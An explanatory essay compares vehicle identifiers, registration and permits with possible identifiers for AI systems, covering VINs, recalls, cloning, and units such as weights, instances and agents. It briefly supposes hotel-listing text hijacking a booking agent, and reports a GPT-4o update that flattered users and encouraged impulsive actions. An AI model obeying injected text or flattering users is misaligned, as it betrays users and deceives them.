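# Separate identifiers, registrations and permits for AI systems: what vehicle registration suggests

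## The three records kept on a car, and the AI terms needed to compare them

Vehicle registration records motor vehicles in an official register so that the authorities can trace each one to a person or organisation. Most countries also keep two other kinds of record: a permanent number that the manufacturer puts on the vehicle, and the approvals, tests and licences that make it lawful to drive. Some AI systems now book travel, write code and spend money with little supervision, and researchers and lawmakers have begun to ask whether AI systems and the chips they run on could have similar records.

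The vehicle identification number (VIN) is a string of 17 characters, unique to one vehicle, that the manufacturer assigns and marks on the body. It identifies the car but not its owner. Registration links the VIN to a named person or organisation responsible for the car. British officials call them the keeper, who need not be the owner. Permission to operate is a looser category that determines whether anyone may use the car. It includes approval of the design, periodic roadworthiness tests and the driver's licence, which is issued to a person and isn't tied to a particular car.

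The UK government's guide *Vehicle registration* requires every registered vehicle to have both a unique, stamped-in VIN and a registration number. The number plate shows the registration number, which people often mistake for the car's identity. That number is an entry in the register, and a keeper can move a personalised one from car to car.

Different organisations write these records at different times. In Britain, the manufacturer writes the VIN once, at the factory. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) keeps the register and updates it when a keeper reports a change. Test centres add a result to a separate database each time they examine the car. If one number were used for all three records, someone would have to restamp the chassis after each sale, and a mechanic checking the car's history would need every number it had carried.

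The table below applies the British rules in *Selling a vehicle*, *Getting an MOT* and *Scrapping your vehicle and insurance write-offs*. The MOT is the British roadworthiness test, and the log book is the document DVLA issues to the keeper.

| Event | Record that changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sale within the UK | Registration | The seller gives DVLA the buyer's name and address, and the buyer becomes the keeper |
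| Export | Registration | DVLA receives the "permanent export" section of the log book, and the buyer uses the rest to register the car abroad |
| Failed test | Permission to operate | The failure goes into the MOT database; if it lists a "dangerous" problem, nobody may drive the car until a garage repairs it |
| New plates | Registration | The same car and keeper get a different registration number |
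| Scrapping | Registration | The scrapyard and the keeper tell DVLA, which closes the record |

The VIN never appears in the middle column. That is the point of having it.

However, a change to one record can affect another. Under the rules in *Sold your vehicle to a private individual or business*, vehicle tax does not pass to the buyer, so a sale also ends one permission, and the new keeper must tax the car before driving it. An exported car must meet the conditions its new country sets. The registration also depends on the identifier more than the reverse. A change of keeper does not affect the VIN, but a keeper whose car lost its VIN in a restoration may keep the old registration number only by proving what the original VIN was. Anyone who cannot prove it must apply for a replacement identity number, have it stamped on the vehicle and register again.

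### A safety recall, step by step

Recalls best show how the records work together. The United States has detailed rules for recalls, and its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes figures on the results.

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that a batch of brake hoses can crack. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), part of the federal regulations, requires the manufacturer to report the defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The report must give the make, line, model year and dates of manufacture of the cars that may be affected. It must also explain how the manufacturer identified this group and estimate what share of it has the defect. The manufacturer can then list the VINs of the cars in the group.

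A list of VINs doesn't include the owners' addresses. The manufacturer sold most of those cars through dealers, and many have been resold since, so it uses registration records to find the owners it must notify of a recall. The U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* require it to notify each owner registered under state law whose name and address it can reasonably find through state records or other sources. If it can't find the registered owner, it must notify the most recent buyer it knows of. Most manufacturers buy state motor vehicle departments' registration data through data brokers, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study that Congress ordered.

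The recall letter goes out by first-class mail within 60 days of the report. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) requires it to open with the words "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL", then state that the notice applies to the reader's vehicle and give that vehicle's VIN, so an owner with two similar cars can tell which one to take in.

A dealer then repairs the car for free, and the manufacturer records the repair under the VIN. The manufacturer must keep a list of each VIN with the registered owner's name and address and the repair status, update it every quarter and retain it for five years. It also sends NHTSA quarterly totals of the cars repaired and of those it could not reach because of export, theft, scrapping or an undelivered notice. Because the recall is tied to the VIN rather than the owner's name, a prospective buyer can enter the VIN on a public website years later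 and see whether the recall is still open.

Manufacturers recalled about 29.3 million vehicles in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). The study for Congress puts the weighted average repair rate at 65.8 percent for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The annual report uses a somewhat different measure, which has ranged from 61.5 to 73.4 percent since 2014 with no steady trend. The highest figure is also the latest, for recalls of 2024. Roughly a third of recalled cars therefore go unrepaired, although some of those have left the country or no longer exist.

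Newer cars are much more likely to be repaired after a recall. According to NHTSA, about 87 percent of recalled cars up to three years old have been repaired, partly because their owners still go back to the dealer who sold them the car. Older cars change hands, and the register lags behind. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles get a new owner or a new address every year. Canvassers who went door to door in one pilot project found that nearly half of the owner registration information was wrong.

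Stale addresses are only one reason recalled cars go unrepaired. In a 2018 survey, about 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not acting on a recall, and others thought the letter was a scam. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times those of manufacturers' own notices. Under a federal grant scheme built around registration renewal, four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and nearly 2 million repairs followed during their programmes.

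An identification number on a product is not enough to reach the person who has it. Tyres carry identification numbers, as cars do, but a tyre manufacturer has only a list of first purchasers to work from, while a carmaker has state registers. Recall completion rates are lower for tyres, child seats and other equipment than for vehicles, and NHTSA attributes this mostly to vehicle registration, which makes owners easier to find.

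American law mostly goes no further than notifying owners of a recall. NHTSA has no power to force owners to repair their cars, and used-car dealers may generally sell a car with an open recall. Some other countries make permission to operate a car depend on the repair. After the recall of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode and throw shrapnel into the cabin, Australia temporarily refused registration to unrepaired vehicles and reached a completion rate of 99.9 percent. NHTSA credits the ban, though other factors probably helped in such a notorious recall. It also cautions that a similar rule in the United States would weigh most on poorer households, who more often own older cars. The Australian ban also shows that registration and permits can overlap. It had force because an unregistered car may not use the road, so registration served as a permit.

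### The AI terms, through one hotel booking

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant on a phone to book two nights in Lisbon for under £300, and the assistant finds a room and pays for it.

The part of an AI system that works out what to do is a model, a trained AI program. A model is defined by its weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy the model exactly, which is not true of a car. The organisation that trained the model is the developer.

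A model cannot book anything on its own, so in this case a travel company has given it written instructions, a connection to hotel booking services, a memory of what the traveller liked last time and the software that runs the arrangement. The model and these additions together make an AI system. Because this system takes actions, such as searching and paying, with little supervision, it is also an agent. The travel company, which runs the system for users, is the deployer. Many firms are both developer and deployer. A system can also use more than one model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which at the time could run on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

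The traveller's exchange with the assistant is an instance, one running use of the system with its own user and history. Thousands of other instances may be running at the same time, and they may behave differently because users give them different instructions, one malfunctions, or an attacker hijacks another. Chan and colleagues define an instance so narrowly that asking for a new version of an answer in a chat session creates a new instance. The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. If the trip were for work, the principal might be the employer.

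Suppose the hotel receives a request for one room and, a minute later, another for twenty, apparently from the same place. The hotel would want to know what sent them.

It may not be able to tell which system sent the requests. They may include the system's name, but an attacker can copy a name. They probably came with an API token, a sort of password that a booking service issues to those who use its interface. Chan and colleagues point out that such tokens usually identify a user or a device, and that they do not identify anyone across different services. An airline that sold the same agent a ticket an hour earlier would hold a different token, and the two businesses could not match them. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but they may still not know which one.

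It is also unclear who is responsible for the requests. The token is linked to an account, which might belong to the traveller, the travel company or a firm in between. After an incident, the authorities may not know whom to investigate, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a system that has gone wrong.

The remaining question is what the agent may do. The traveller wanted one room, but the hotel usually can't see that limit or check whether the system has passed any safety assessment, so it knows less about the agent than about the cars in its garage.

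A recall would run into the same difficulty. If the developer found that text hidden in hotel listings could hijack its model, it could immediately name the faulty model, as a carmaker names a model year. The travel company could then correct all the instances it runs at once, whereas brake hoses have to be replaced car by car. But a hotel that had already taken bookings from hijacked instances would have no number to check against the developer's notice. And if someone was running the agent on a private computer from copied weights, the developer would have no register in which to look that person up.

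## How the vehicle identification number works

American carmakers began putting identification numbers on their vehicles in 1954. Formats differed between companies and even between divisions of the same company, and many of the numbers were little more than serial numbers.

A federal standard for vehicle identification numbers took effect in 1969, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Identification Number Requirements*, the 2008 rule that revised the system. The 1969 standard required carmakers to sink or emboss the number permanently on a part visible through the glass to someone standing by the left windscreen pillar. Carmakers could not reuse a number within ten years.

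A carmakers' association and Volkswagen of America petitioned NHTSA for a fully standardised number. NHTSA took up the question in 1976 and published a rule in 1978. From the 1981 model year, every new road vehicle sold in the United States needed a VIN of 17 characters in a fixed format, and no two vehicles made within 30 years of each other could share one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO 3779, which covers the structure of the VIN, in 1979 and ISO 3780, which covers the code that identifies the manufacturer, in 1980. The American rules are stricter in places, but a VIN from Germany or Japan has the same length and general layout.

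By 2005 the supply of unused VINs was running out. A technical committee of carmakers, insurers and officials warned NHTSA that duplicates might appear from the 2010 model year. The main shortage was in the three-character manufacturer codes that begin each VIN. These had to identify the make as well as the company, so a large manufacturer that sold cars under several names used up several codes. In 2008 NHTSA moved the make to the middle of the VIN, where there was more room, and allowed more combinations of letters and digits there. It also extended the ban on duplicates to 60 years, counted from the 1980 model year, which takes the present system to 2039.

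State environmental agencies wanted NHTSA to use the revision to add more information, such as whether a car met California's emission standards. NHTSA saw merit in the idea but left it for a later review because it urgently needed to keep identification numbers from running out.

### The 17 positions

A VIN may contain any digit and any letter except I, O and Q, which are easy to misread as 1 and 0. The table below splits an invented VIN, 1M8GDM9AXKP042788, into its parts, following the current federal rule, *Content requirements* in the eCFR.

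| Position | In the example | What it holds | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1M8 | Manufacturer and type of vehicle | A central body, SAE International |
| 4–8 | GDM9A | Description of the vehicle | The manufacturer, which files a key with NHTSA |
| 9 | X | Check digit | Nobody; a formula gives it |
| 10 | K | Model year | A table in the federal rule |
| 11 | P | Factory | The manufacturer |
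| 12–17 | 042788 | Serial number | The manufacturer, in order of production |

The year codes repeat every 30 years, so K can mean 1989 or 2019. For cars and light trucks, a digit in position 7 means 1980 to 2009 and a letter means 2010 to 2039. If the example were a car, the 9 in position 7 would mean that K stood for 1989. BMW and Daimler asked NHTSA to allow either a digit or a letter in that position, which BMW said would keep costs down. NHTSA refused because the VIN would then no longer distinguish the two periods.

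Positions 4 to 8 describe the vehicle in a code that can be read only with the manufacturer's key. For a car, the key must make it possible to work out the make, line, series, body type and engine type, and the location of every seat belt and airbag. In 2008 the carmakers' trade association objected to the last requirement, arguing that every small change to the airbags during a production run could force a company to create new VINs. NHTSA answered that a company could keep the VINs and send in an amended key stating that cars above a certain serial number had the new equipment.

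### Who gives out the numbers

No government office issues individual VINs. Under a contract with NHTSA, SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) assigns manufacturer codes to companies in the United States for free. A company may ask for a particular code, and SAE checks that nobody else has it or has reserved it.

The company then numbers its own cars. Every VIN is different as long as no two companies share a code and no company uses the same remaining characters twice. A factory can number each car without asking anyone or reporting it to SAE.

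A manufacturer that makes fewer than 1,000 vehicles of a type each year gets a longer code, with a 9 in position 3 and the rest of the code in positions 12 to 14. This leaves three digits for serial numbers, enough for a thousand vehicles, and saves the shorter codes for companies that need more serial numbers.

The government mostly keeps records. A manufacturer must send NHTSA its code at least 60 days before it puts the first VIN on a vehicle, and normally the key at least 60 days before the first vehicle goes on sale. NHTSA does not routinely approve these filings, but it contacts the manufacturer if something needs correcting.

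Several firms may work on one vehicle, so delegating the assignment of VINs could easily leave it with two. The rules therefore assign the task to the firm that starts building the vehicle. If one company builds a truck's chassis and another adds the body, the first assigns the VIN. Importers and firms that later alter a finished vehicle must use the existing number. When an imported car's number does not fit the American format, the importer adds a plate reading "SUBSTITUTE FOR U.S. VIN", followed by the original manufacturer's number. The plate must not cover the original number. As an exception, some rebuilt cars get a new number.

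### The check digit, worked through

The character in position 9 lets a clerk or computer test whether somebody has copied a VIN correctly. The calculation uses the other 16 characters and has four steps.

1. Turn each letter into a number. A to H count as 1 to 8, J to N as 1 to 5, P as 7, R as 9, and S to Z as 2 to 9. Digits keep their own value.
2. Multiply each value by a fixed weight for its position.
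3. Add up the results.
4. Divide by 11 and take the remainder. If the remainder is 10, write X, so that the answer fits in one character.

For 1M8GDM9AXKP042788, the working looks like this:

| Position | Character | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | M | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | G | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | D | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | M | 4 | 3 | 12 |
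| 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | X | – | – | – |
| 10 | K | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 11 | P | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The products add up to 351. Dividing 351 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, so the check digit is X, which matches the character in position 9.

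Suppose a clerk types N instead of M in the second position. N counts as 5 rather than 4, and the weight there is 7, so the total rises by 7 to 358. The remainder is now 6, so position 9 should hold a 6. It holds an X, so the computer rejects the number.

The check digit catches any single wrong character whose value differs from the right one. The error changes the total by the position's weight multiplied by the difference between the two values. Both numbers are smaller than 11, and 11 is prime, so their product can't be a multiple of 11 and the remainder must change. The check digit usually catches a swap of two neighbouring characters too, because neighbouring positions have different weights.

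The test still misses some mistakes. The letters A and J and the digit 1 all count as 1, so if a clerk began the example with J, the code for Japan, instead of 1, a code for the United States, the number would still pass. A number with several errors has roughly a one in eleven chance of passing.

The check digit gives no protection against fraud. The formula is public, so a forger who invents a VIN can work out the right character in a minute, and one who copies a genuine VIN copies the correct check digit with it. The only purpose the eCFR gives for the check digit is verifying the accuracy of a transcription, and European rules do not require one.

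### What ties the number to the car

The American rules make a VIN hard to remove without leaving a trace. It must appear indelibly on a part of the vehicle that is removed only for repair, or on a plate or label permanently fixed to such a part. On cars and light trucks, someone with normal eyesight must be able to read it through the glass from outside in daylight.

The eCFR's *Federal Motor Vehicle Theft Prevention Standard* requires manufacturers to mark up to 18 major parts of many vehicles, including the engine, gearbox, doors, bumpers and bonnet, because one number on the dashboard would do little against thieves who break cars up for parts. Manufacturers generally use the full VIN, though some may put a shortened version on engines and gearboxes. If they use labels, the labels must resist counterfeiting, tear or become illegible when peeled off, and leave residue that shows an investigator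 there was once a label. A replacement part carries the letter R and its maker's trademark instead of a VIN, so a new door does not pass for the original.

This second layer leaves out many vehicles. Manufacturers can get an exemption for models with approved antitheft devices, and exempt models include the Toyota Camry and Corolla, the Honda Civic, and Tesla's Models 3, S, X and Y. The standard also doesn't cover trucks rated above 6,000 pounds.

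Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who knowingly removes or alters an identification number on a vehicle or part faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The law exempts scrap processors, repairers who need to disturb the number to do the work, and people who lawfully restore or replace it. Scrap processors and repairers lose their exemption if they know the vehicle or part is stolen.

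### Cloning

Car thieves can get around these checks by giving a stolen car the VIN of another real car, which police call cloning. The check digit is correct, and a search returns a car that nobody has reported stolen. A careful thief copies the VIN from a car of the same model, because positions 4 to 8 describe the vehicle.

In England, Avon and Somerset Police's *Consumers warned as police report an increase in cloned vehicles being seized* (2026) reports that officers seized at least one cloned vehicle a week on average in 2025, twice as many as in 2023. Thieves used to change only the number plates. The force's examiner now finds false VINs, replacement labels and reprogrammed electronics, and sometimes new locks and keys. The results of ordinary online checks look normal because they describe the genuine car whose identity was copied.

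The buyer of a cloned car loses the car and usually the money paid for it. The owner of the genuine car may receive penalty notices for somebody else's driving. Thieves sometimes put one identity on several stolen cars, so a single copied number can harm several people.

Cloned cars can turn up far from where they were stolen. In April 2025, a sheriff's office in Hays County, Texas, recovered four cloned GMC Denalis worth about $220,000, which their owners had reported stolen in Dallas, Houston and Connecticut (Insurance Journal, 2025). The sellers advertised them on Facebook Marketplace well below market price and gave every buyer a fake title, the document that proves ownership in the United States.

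Nobody has a good count of cloned vehicles on the road. CARFAX Canada estimates that cloning has affected more than 372,000 vehicles in Canada, according to Insurance Business' *VIN cloning surge adds pressure to Canada's auto insurers*. That figure needs some caution because the company sells vehicle history reports to worried buyers, and "affected" may include the genuine cars as well as the stolen ones. Still, the problem would not show up in theft statistics alone. Car theft in Calgary has fallen by 8 percent since 2024, yet LiveWire Calgary's *Auto VIN cloning worsening in Alberta despite Calgary’s decreasing theft rate* (2026) reports that the police and owners are recovering a smaller share of stolen vehicles across Alberta.

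### How comparing records exposes a clone

An inspector who looks at one cloned car may find nothing wrong with it. People detect the fraud when they notice that two cars have the same VIN, or that a car recorded as scrapped appears to be in use again. To notice this, they need to be able to compare entries across registers.

In the United States each state issues its own titles, so a thief can take a car across a state line and apply for a new title. In 1992 Congress ordered a national database to close this gap, the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS). An association of state and provincial motor vehicle officials runs it under the Department of Justice. The department's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS)* (2009) explains how a state uses the database.

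Suppose a thief copies the VIN of a pickup titled in Ohio onto a stolen pickup, forges an Ohio title and sells the truck to a buyer in Michigan. When the buyer applies for a Michigan title, the state's title office looks up the VIN in a national index. The index lists the state that last issued a title, and Michigan's system retrieves the details from Ohio. If the forged title doesn't match Ohio's record, the office can refuse the application.

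If Michigan accepts the forgery, it issues a title and the database notifies Ohio, which can then deactivate its own record. But the real owner still has their pickup in Ohio. The duplicate will probably be discovered when that owner tries to sell the truck or learns that their title is no longer valid.

Thieves can avoid this conflict by taking the VIN of a wreck. If an insurer has written off a car but its title doesn't mention the damage, the VIN looks clean and no second car is on the road to expose the clone. The Department of Justice noted that a "clean title" wreck could more than quadruple the profit on a clone, so its 2009 rule required insurers, junkyards and salvage yards to report the vehicles they handle. They submitted 16.9 million records in the year to September 2024, according to the department's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*. Before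 issuing new titles that year, Connecticut caught 704 vehicles that had already been reported as junk. Texas found 166 cases in which such a vehicle already had a new title.

Gaps in coverage used to weaken the whole system. In 2009 only 13 states participated fully, and investigators found that criminals were targeting the others. The Department of Justice forecast that cloning "would be virtually eliminated if every state participated as required". It cited a state that had used the system to crack a ring that had cloned more than 250 vehicles, worth $8 million. The department rejected an objection from one member of the public, who predicted that the rule would drive out the clumsier criminals and make the rest more sophisticated.

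The database now holds 680 million current title records and 99 percent of American title data, and every state except Hawaii takes part. Cloning still happens. Connecticut identified 40 cloned vehicles in the year to September 2024, Michigan more than ten and Wisconsin five, and the Texas trucks turned up the following spring. These numbers are small, but they include only the clones that states noticed and chose to report, so they don't measure how many got through or how many thieves the system deterred. They do rule out the strong form of the 2009 forecast, and the reprogrammed electronics in England look much like what the objector expected.

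Comparing a VIN with existing title records doesn't always protect buyers from cloned numbers, partly because the comparison happens when somebody applies for a title, and the buyer has usually paid by then. A buyer can order a history report before the sale, but a report on a cloned VIN gives the history of the car the number was copied from. If that car is abroad, there may be no American title to conflict with the new application.

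Comparing records also produces many false alarms. Indiana listed 2,685 cloned vehicles in the Department of Justice report, but added that each match was more likely a data-entry error than a clone. It gave the same figure for stolen vehicles, which makes both counts hard to use. Wisconsin's staff dealt with 1,892 mismatches between titles and the database, many of them caused by bad paperwork or typing, and the state cancelled or withheld 162 fraudulent titles as a result, about one for every twelve mismatches. Staff have to check every mismatch to find the fraudulent titles, and in doubtful cases an inspector has to look at the car. Michigan ordered more than twenty such inspections, and about half found a cloned or retagged vehicle.

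### Lessons for other identifiers

The VIN works best where the people who handle the car later have the least to do. The manufacturer issues it once, before the car is registered in any state, so no state has to renumber the car.

Because VINs share a format, any state can check one for copying errors and look it up in the national index without knowing which company built the car. Only the manufacturer codes need central control to keep the numbers distinct, and manufacturers can assign the rest of each number themselves.

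Leaving the owner out of the VIN keeps the number valid after a sale and also protects the owner's privacy. The law can require the VIN to be visible from the street because a passer-by who copies it learns the car's model and year but nothing about its owner. Identifying the owner requires access to the register, which the authorities can restrict.

Including a description of the car in the number is a weaker part of the design. Putting the make in the manufacturer code helped use up the supply of those codes, and once the one-character year code began to repeat, position 7 was needed to distinguish the years. A plain serial number with the details in a separate record would have avoided both problems, but a mechanic without access to the record would learn nothing about the car from the number.

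The VIN's physical attachment to the car is its hardest feature to carry over to software. Anyone who can read a VIN can copy it, so its value as evidence depends on being stamped into metal and printed on labels fixed to the car, and on belonging to only one car. A number stored in a file of model weights would be copied along with the file, so finding the same number on two copies of a model would not necessarily be a sign of fraud or error, as it would be on two cars.

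## What counts as one AI system

Anyone who wants to number AI systems must first decide what gets a number. Carmakers seldom face this question because a car remains one object from factory to scrapyard. But owners replace engines, cut off roofs and convert petrol cars to electric power, so officials have had to write rules for when the result is still the same car.

### Rules for altered cars

American rules fix a vehicle's identity early in its construction. The first builder's VIN normally stays with the vehicle through later alterations, so nobody has to judge how much of the original is left. NHTSA defines when a vehicle is complete enough to number. An "incomplete vehicle" must have at least a frame and chassis, power train, steering, suspension and brakes, to the extent that the finished vehicle will have them, and must still need more work than painting or attaching mirrors.

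Britain used to make that judgment by counting points. An owner who rebuilt or "radically altered" a vehicle needed eight points to keep its registration number. The chassis, bodyshell or frame earned five if it was unaltered and either original or new from the manufacturer. The suspension, axles, transmission and steering earned two each, and the engine one. A car with a cut or second-hand chassis lost its number whatever the other parts scored. Its owner had to put it through an approval test, and DVLA gave it a registration beginning with Q to warn buyers that its age or identity was in doubt.

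DVLA replaced this policy on 26 August 2025, after a call for evidence that drew more than 1,350 responses (DVLA, 2025). Structurally modified cars and electric conversions can now keep their VIN and registration number if the keeper reports the change. Like-for-like repairs don't need to be reported. Under the current guidance, *Structurally modified vehicles*, structural modifications include removing the roof and drilling an extra hole within 30 centimetres of a seatbelt mounting. The keeper sends DVLA photographs of the original VIN and of the work, and DVLA issues a new log book with a note that the vehicle differs from the manufacturer's specification. DVLA still issues Q plates to vehicles whose age or identity is in doubt.

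According to Classic & Sports Car's *New DVLA policy supports classic cars* (2025), DVLA made the change because it accepted that a car's history is easier to trace if the car keeps its old number with a "modified" marker than if officials erase the VIN and start again. Owners who lost a number under the old policy can reapply, with no time limit.

The points test measured how much of the original car was left, while the new policy lets the car keep its number and records changes to it. Recording changes suits software better, because developers may change it every few weeks and there is no agreed way to score how much of a model survives retraining.

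However, both policies rely on a car having only one successor. Eight points is more than half of the 14 available, so two cars built from one car's original parts could never both qualify. But two exact copies of an AI model would each score full marks.

### Six things that could carry the number

The table below lists six possible units for AI. It omits the keeper because the keeper is responsible for the units rather than being one of them.

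| Unit | What makes it the same one | What it is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every number in the file is the same | Recalling a faulty model from everyone who uses it | One file can serve millions of unrelated conversations |
| Named version | The developer still uses the name | Telling the public which product has a problem | The developer can change the model behind the name |
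| Deployed system | The same model, instructions, tools and software | Safety tests, and complaints about a service | One edited instruction makes a new system |
| Instance | One user and one history of interaction | Tracing a particular act, or blocking one hijacked run | It may last only seconds |
| Agent with lasting memory | The same store of memories, kept between tasks | Building up a track record over months | The owner can copy, edit or merge the memories |
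| Group of agents | A shared task or controller | Harm that no single agent caused alone | Members come and go, and may run on rival companies' models |

Cars also have levels, such as the make, the model year and the individual vehicle, but each level fits inside the one above it. A car's model year never changes, so the manufacturer can include it in the VIN. AI units can overlap, because an agent with lasting memory can move from one model to another, and a group may use several models at once. A single number covering every level from the weights down to the instance would have to change whenever an agent moved to another model.

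Philosophers have drawn up similar lists. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, describes experiments with six framings of an AI "self": the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the tools around it. The paper also discusses the view that an AI system remains the same one as long as it is equally trustworthy in the same situations. A hotel taking a booking might like that definition, because it wants to know whether the system is trustworthy. But someone would have to test the system to identify it, and an identifier is meant to let people look up the test results without repeating the tests.

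Engineers who write internet standards have run into the same ambiguity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of OAuth at IETF 127, a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force in San Francisco. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another service. It gives each program a client identifier, but people have not always been precise about whether that identifier refers to a piece of software or to one particular instance of it. The distinction mattered less when programs did not create other programs to do part of their work.

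### One purchasing agent, counted four ways

Suppose a firm runs an agent that buys office supplies. It remembers which suppliers deliver late and what the firm last paid. As the firm gets busier, it makes some changes, and the number of AI systems it then runs depends on what one counts as a system.

| Step | By weights | By lasting memory | By instance | By keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm starts with one agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
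| It copies the agent, memory included, so that three are running | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| It moves one copy to a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Another copy starts ten short-lived helpers | 2 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| The helpers finish | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The helpers run on the original model and keep no memory after their task, so they add to only one column. If they have their own instructions, a count of deployed systems would give three: the original system, the one with the fine-tuned model, and the one the helpers use.

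None of these counts is wrong. Even counting the memories as three is a choice, because their contents are identical just after the copying. They count as three because each will record different things from then on.

Suppose one helper orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40. The supplier wants to know who will pay for them or take them back, so it needs to identify the keeper. The firm's engineers want to know whether the mistake came from a bad entry in the shared memory, because the other two copies would have the same entry. The developer of the original model wants to know whether its model or the fine-tuned one made the error. To block the faulty helper without cutting off the whole firm, the supplier would need to identify the instance, although the helper may have finished by then.

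The choice of unit matters even more when a rule depends on the count. If a bank let each agent spend £1,000 a day, the firm could spend £2,000 if agents were counted by weights, £3,000 if counted by lasting memory and £13,000 if counted by instance. The firm could raise the last figure at any time by starting more helpers. A spending limit should therefore be tied to the keeper's number, which the firm can't multiply so easily, even though that number can't identify the helper that ordered the chairs.

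### Same name, different behaviour

Two incidents in 2025 show what happens when the only identifier that users see is the name of the model.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new training, under the same name. It began rolling out another update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

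Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

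Within a week, the system called GPT-4o ran on two sets of weights, and its instructions changed at least once. A user who received a worrying reply that weekend could report the name and date, but during a rollout those would not identify the version that produced it. A number for the weights would have distinguished the old model from the new one, but it would have stayed the same after Sunday night's change of instructions, which altered the deployed system but not the weights.

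The rollback also has no equivalent in cars, because OpenAI could restore the earlier version exactly, while a garage that undoes a modification only gets close to the original. An identifier for weights should therefore return to its old value after a rollback, and an investigator would need the dates each version was in use as well as a list of versions.

Anthropic had the opposite problem a few months later, when its models stayed the same but their answers got worse. Users began reporting degraded or inconsistent responses from Claude in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems looked like normal variation at first, but Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that ran the models on three hardware platforms.

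Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how hard it was to work out which models were involved. On 12 September, the company was still adding Opus 3 to the models affected by the second issue.

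An identifier for the weights would have been the same for good and bad answers. An identifier for the deployed system might not have distinguished them either. Strictly speaking, a misconfigured server was running a different system, but a deployer issues a new identifier only for changes it knows about, and Anthropic did not know about these. An automatic record of which server handled each request, and in which configuration, would have helped.

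Chan and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their own unit, the instance. They treat instances as independent unless they interact, but concede that implementation errors could let two instances on the same chip interfere with each other. Investigators would then blame the wrong instance even though the identifiers were correct.

### What a user is talking to

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what a person is talking to in a conversation with an AI. David Chalmers gives the best-known answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), where he argues that people talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation.

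Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the options Chalmers considered. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that stays the same during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip handles many people's conversations at once. A "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, fits better, but some services switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

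Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model matters more than that. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal results for every token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce the next one. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at most a twentieth the size of the leading models, predicting the token after the 101st draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the first 100. These links carry much more information than the written transcript, and they connect the parts of a conversation with one model. On this view, a new model that takes over the conversation is a new individual.

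The purchasing agent that the firm moved to a fine-tuned model is such a case. If its memory counts as a thread, Chalmers's view implies that the same agent continued, while Beckmann and Butlin's view suggests that a new agent inherited the old one's notes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both views, arguing that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything to persist through it. He calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion.

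An AI system's persona can also change during a conversation while the model stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which carefully chosen examples pushed an ordinary assistant into a persona with values incompatible with its earlier ones. They take seriously the idea that one mind has then replaced another, but they also note the objection that the new persona still has access to everything from earlier in the conversation. A register would show nothing unusual, because the weights and user would be the same and the conversation history would be continuous.

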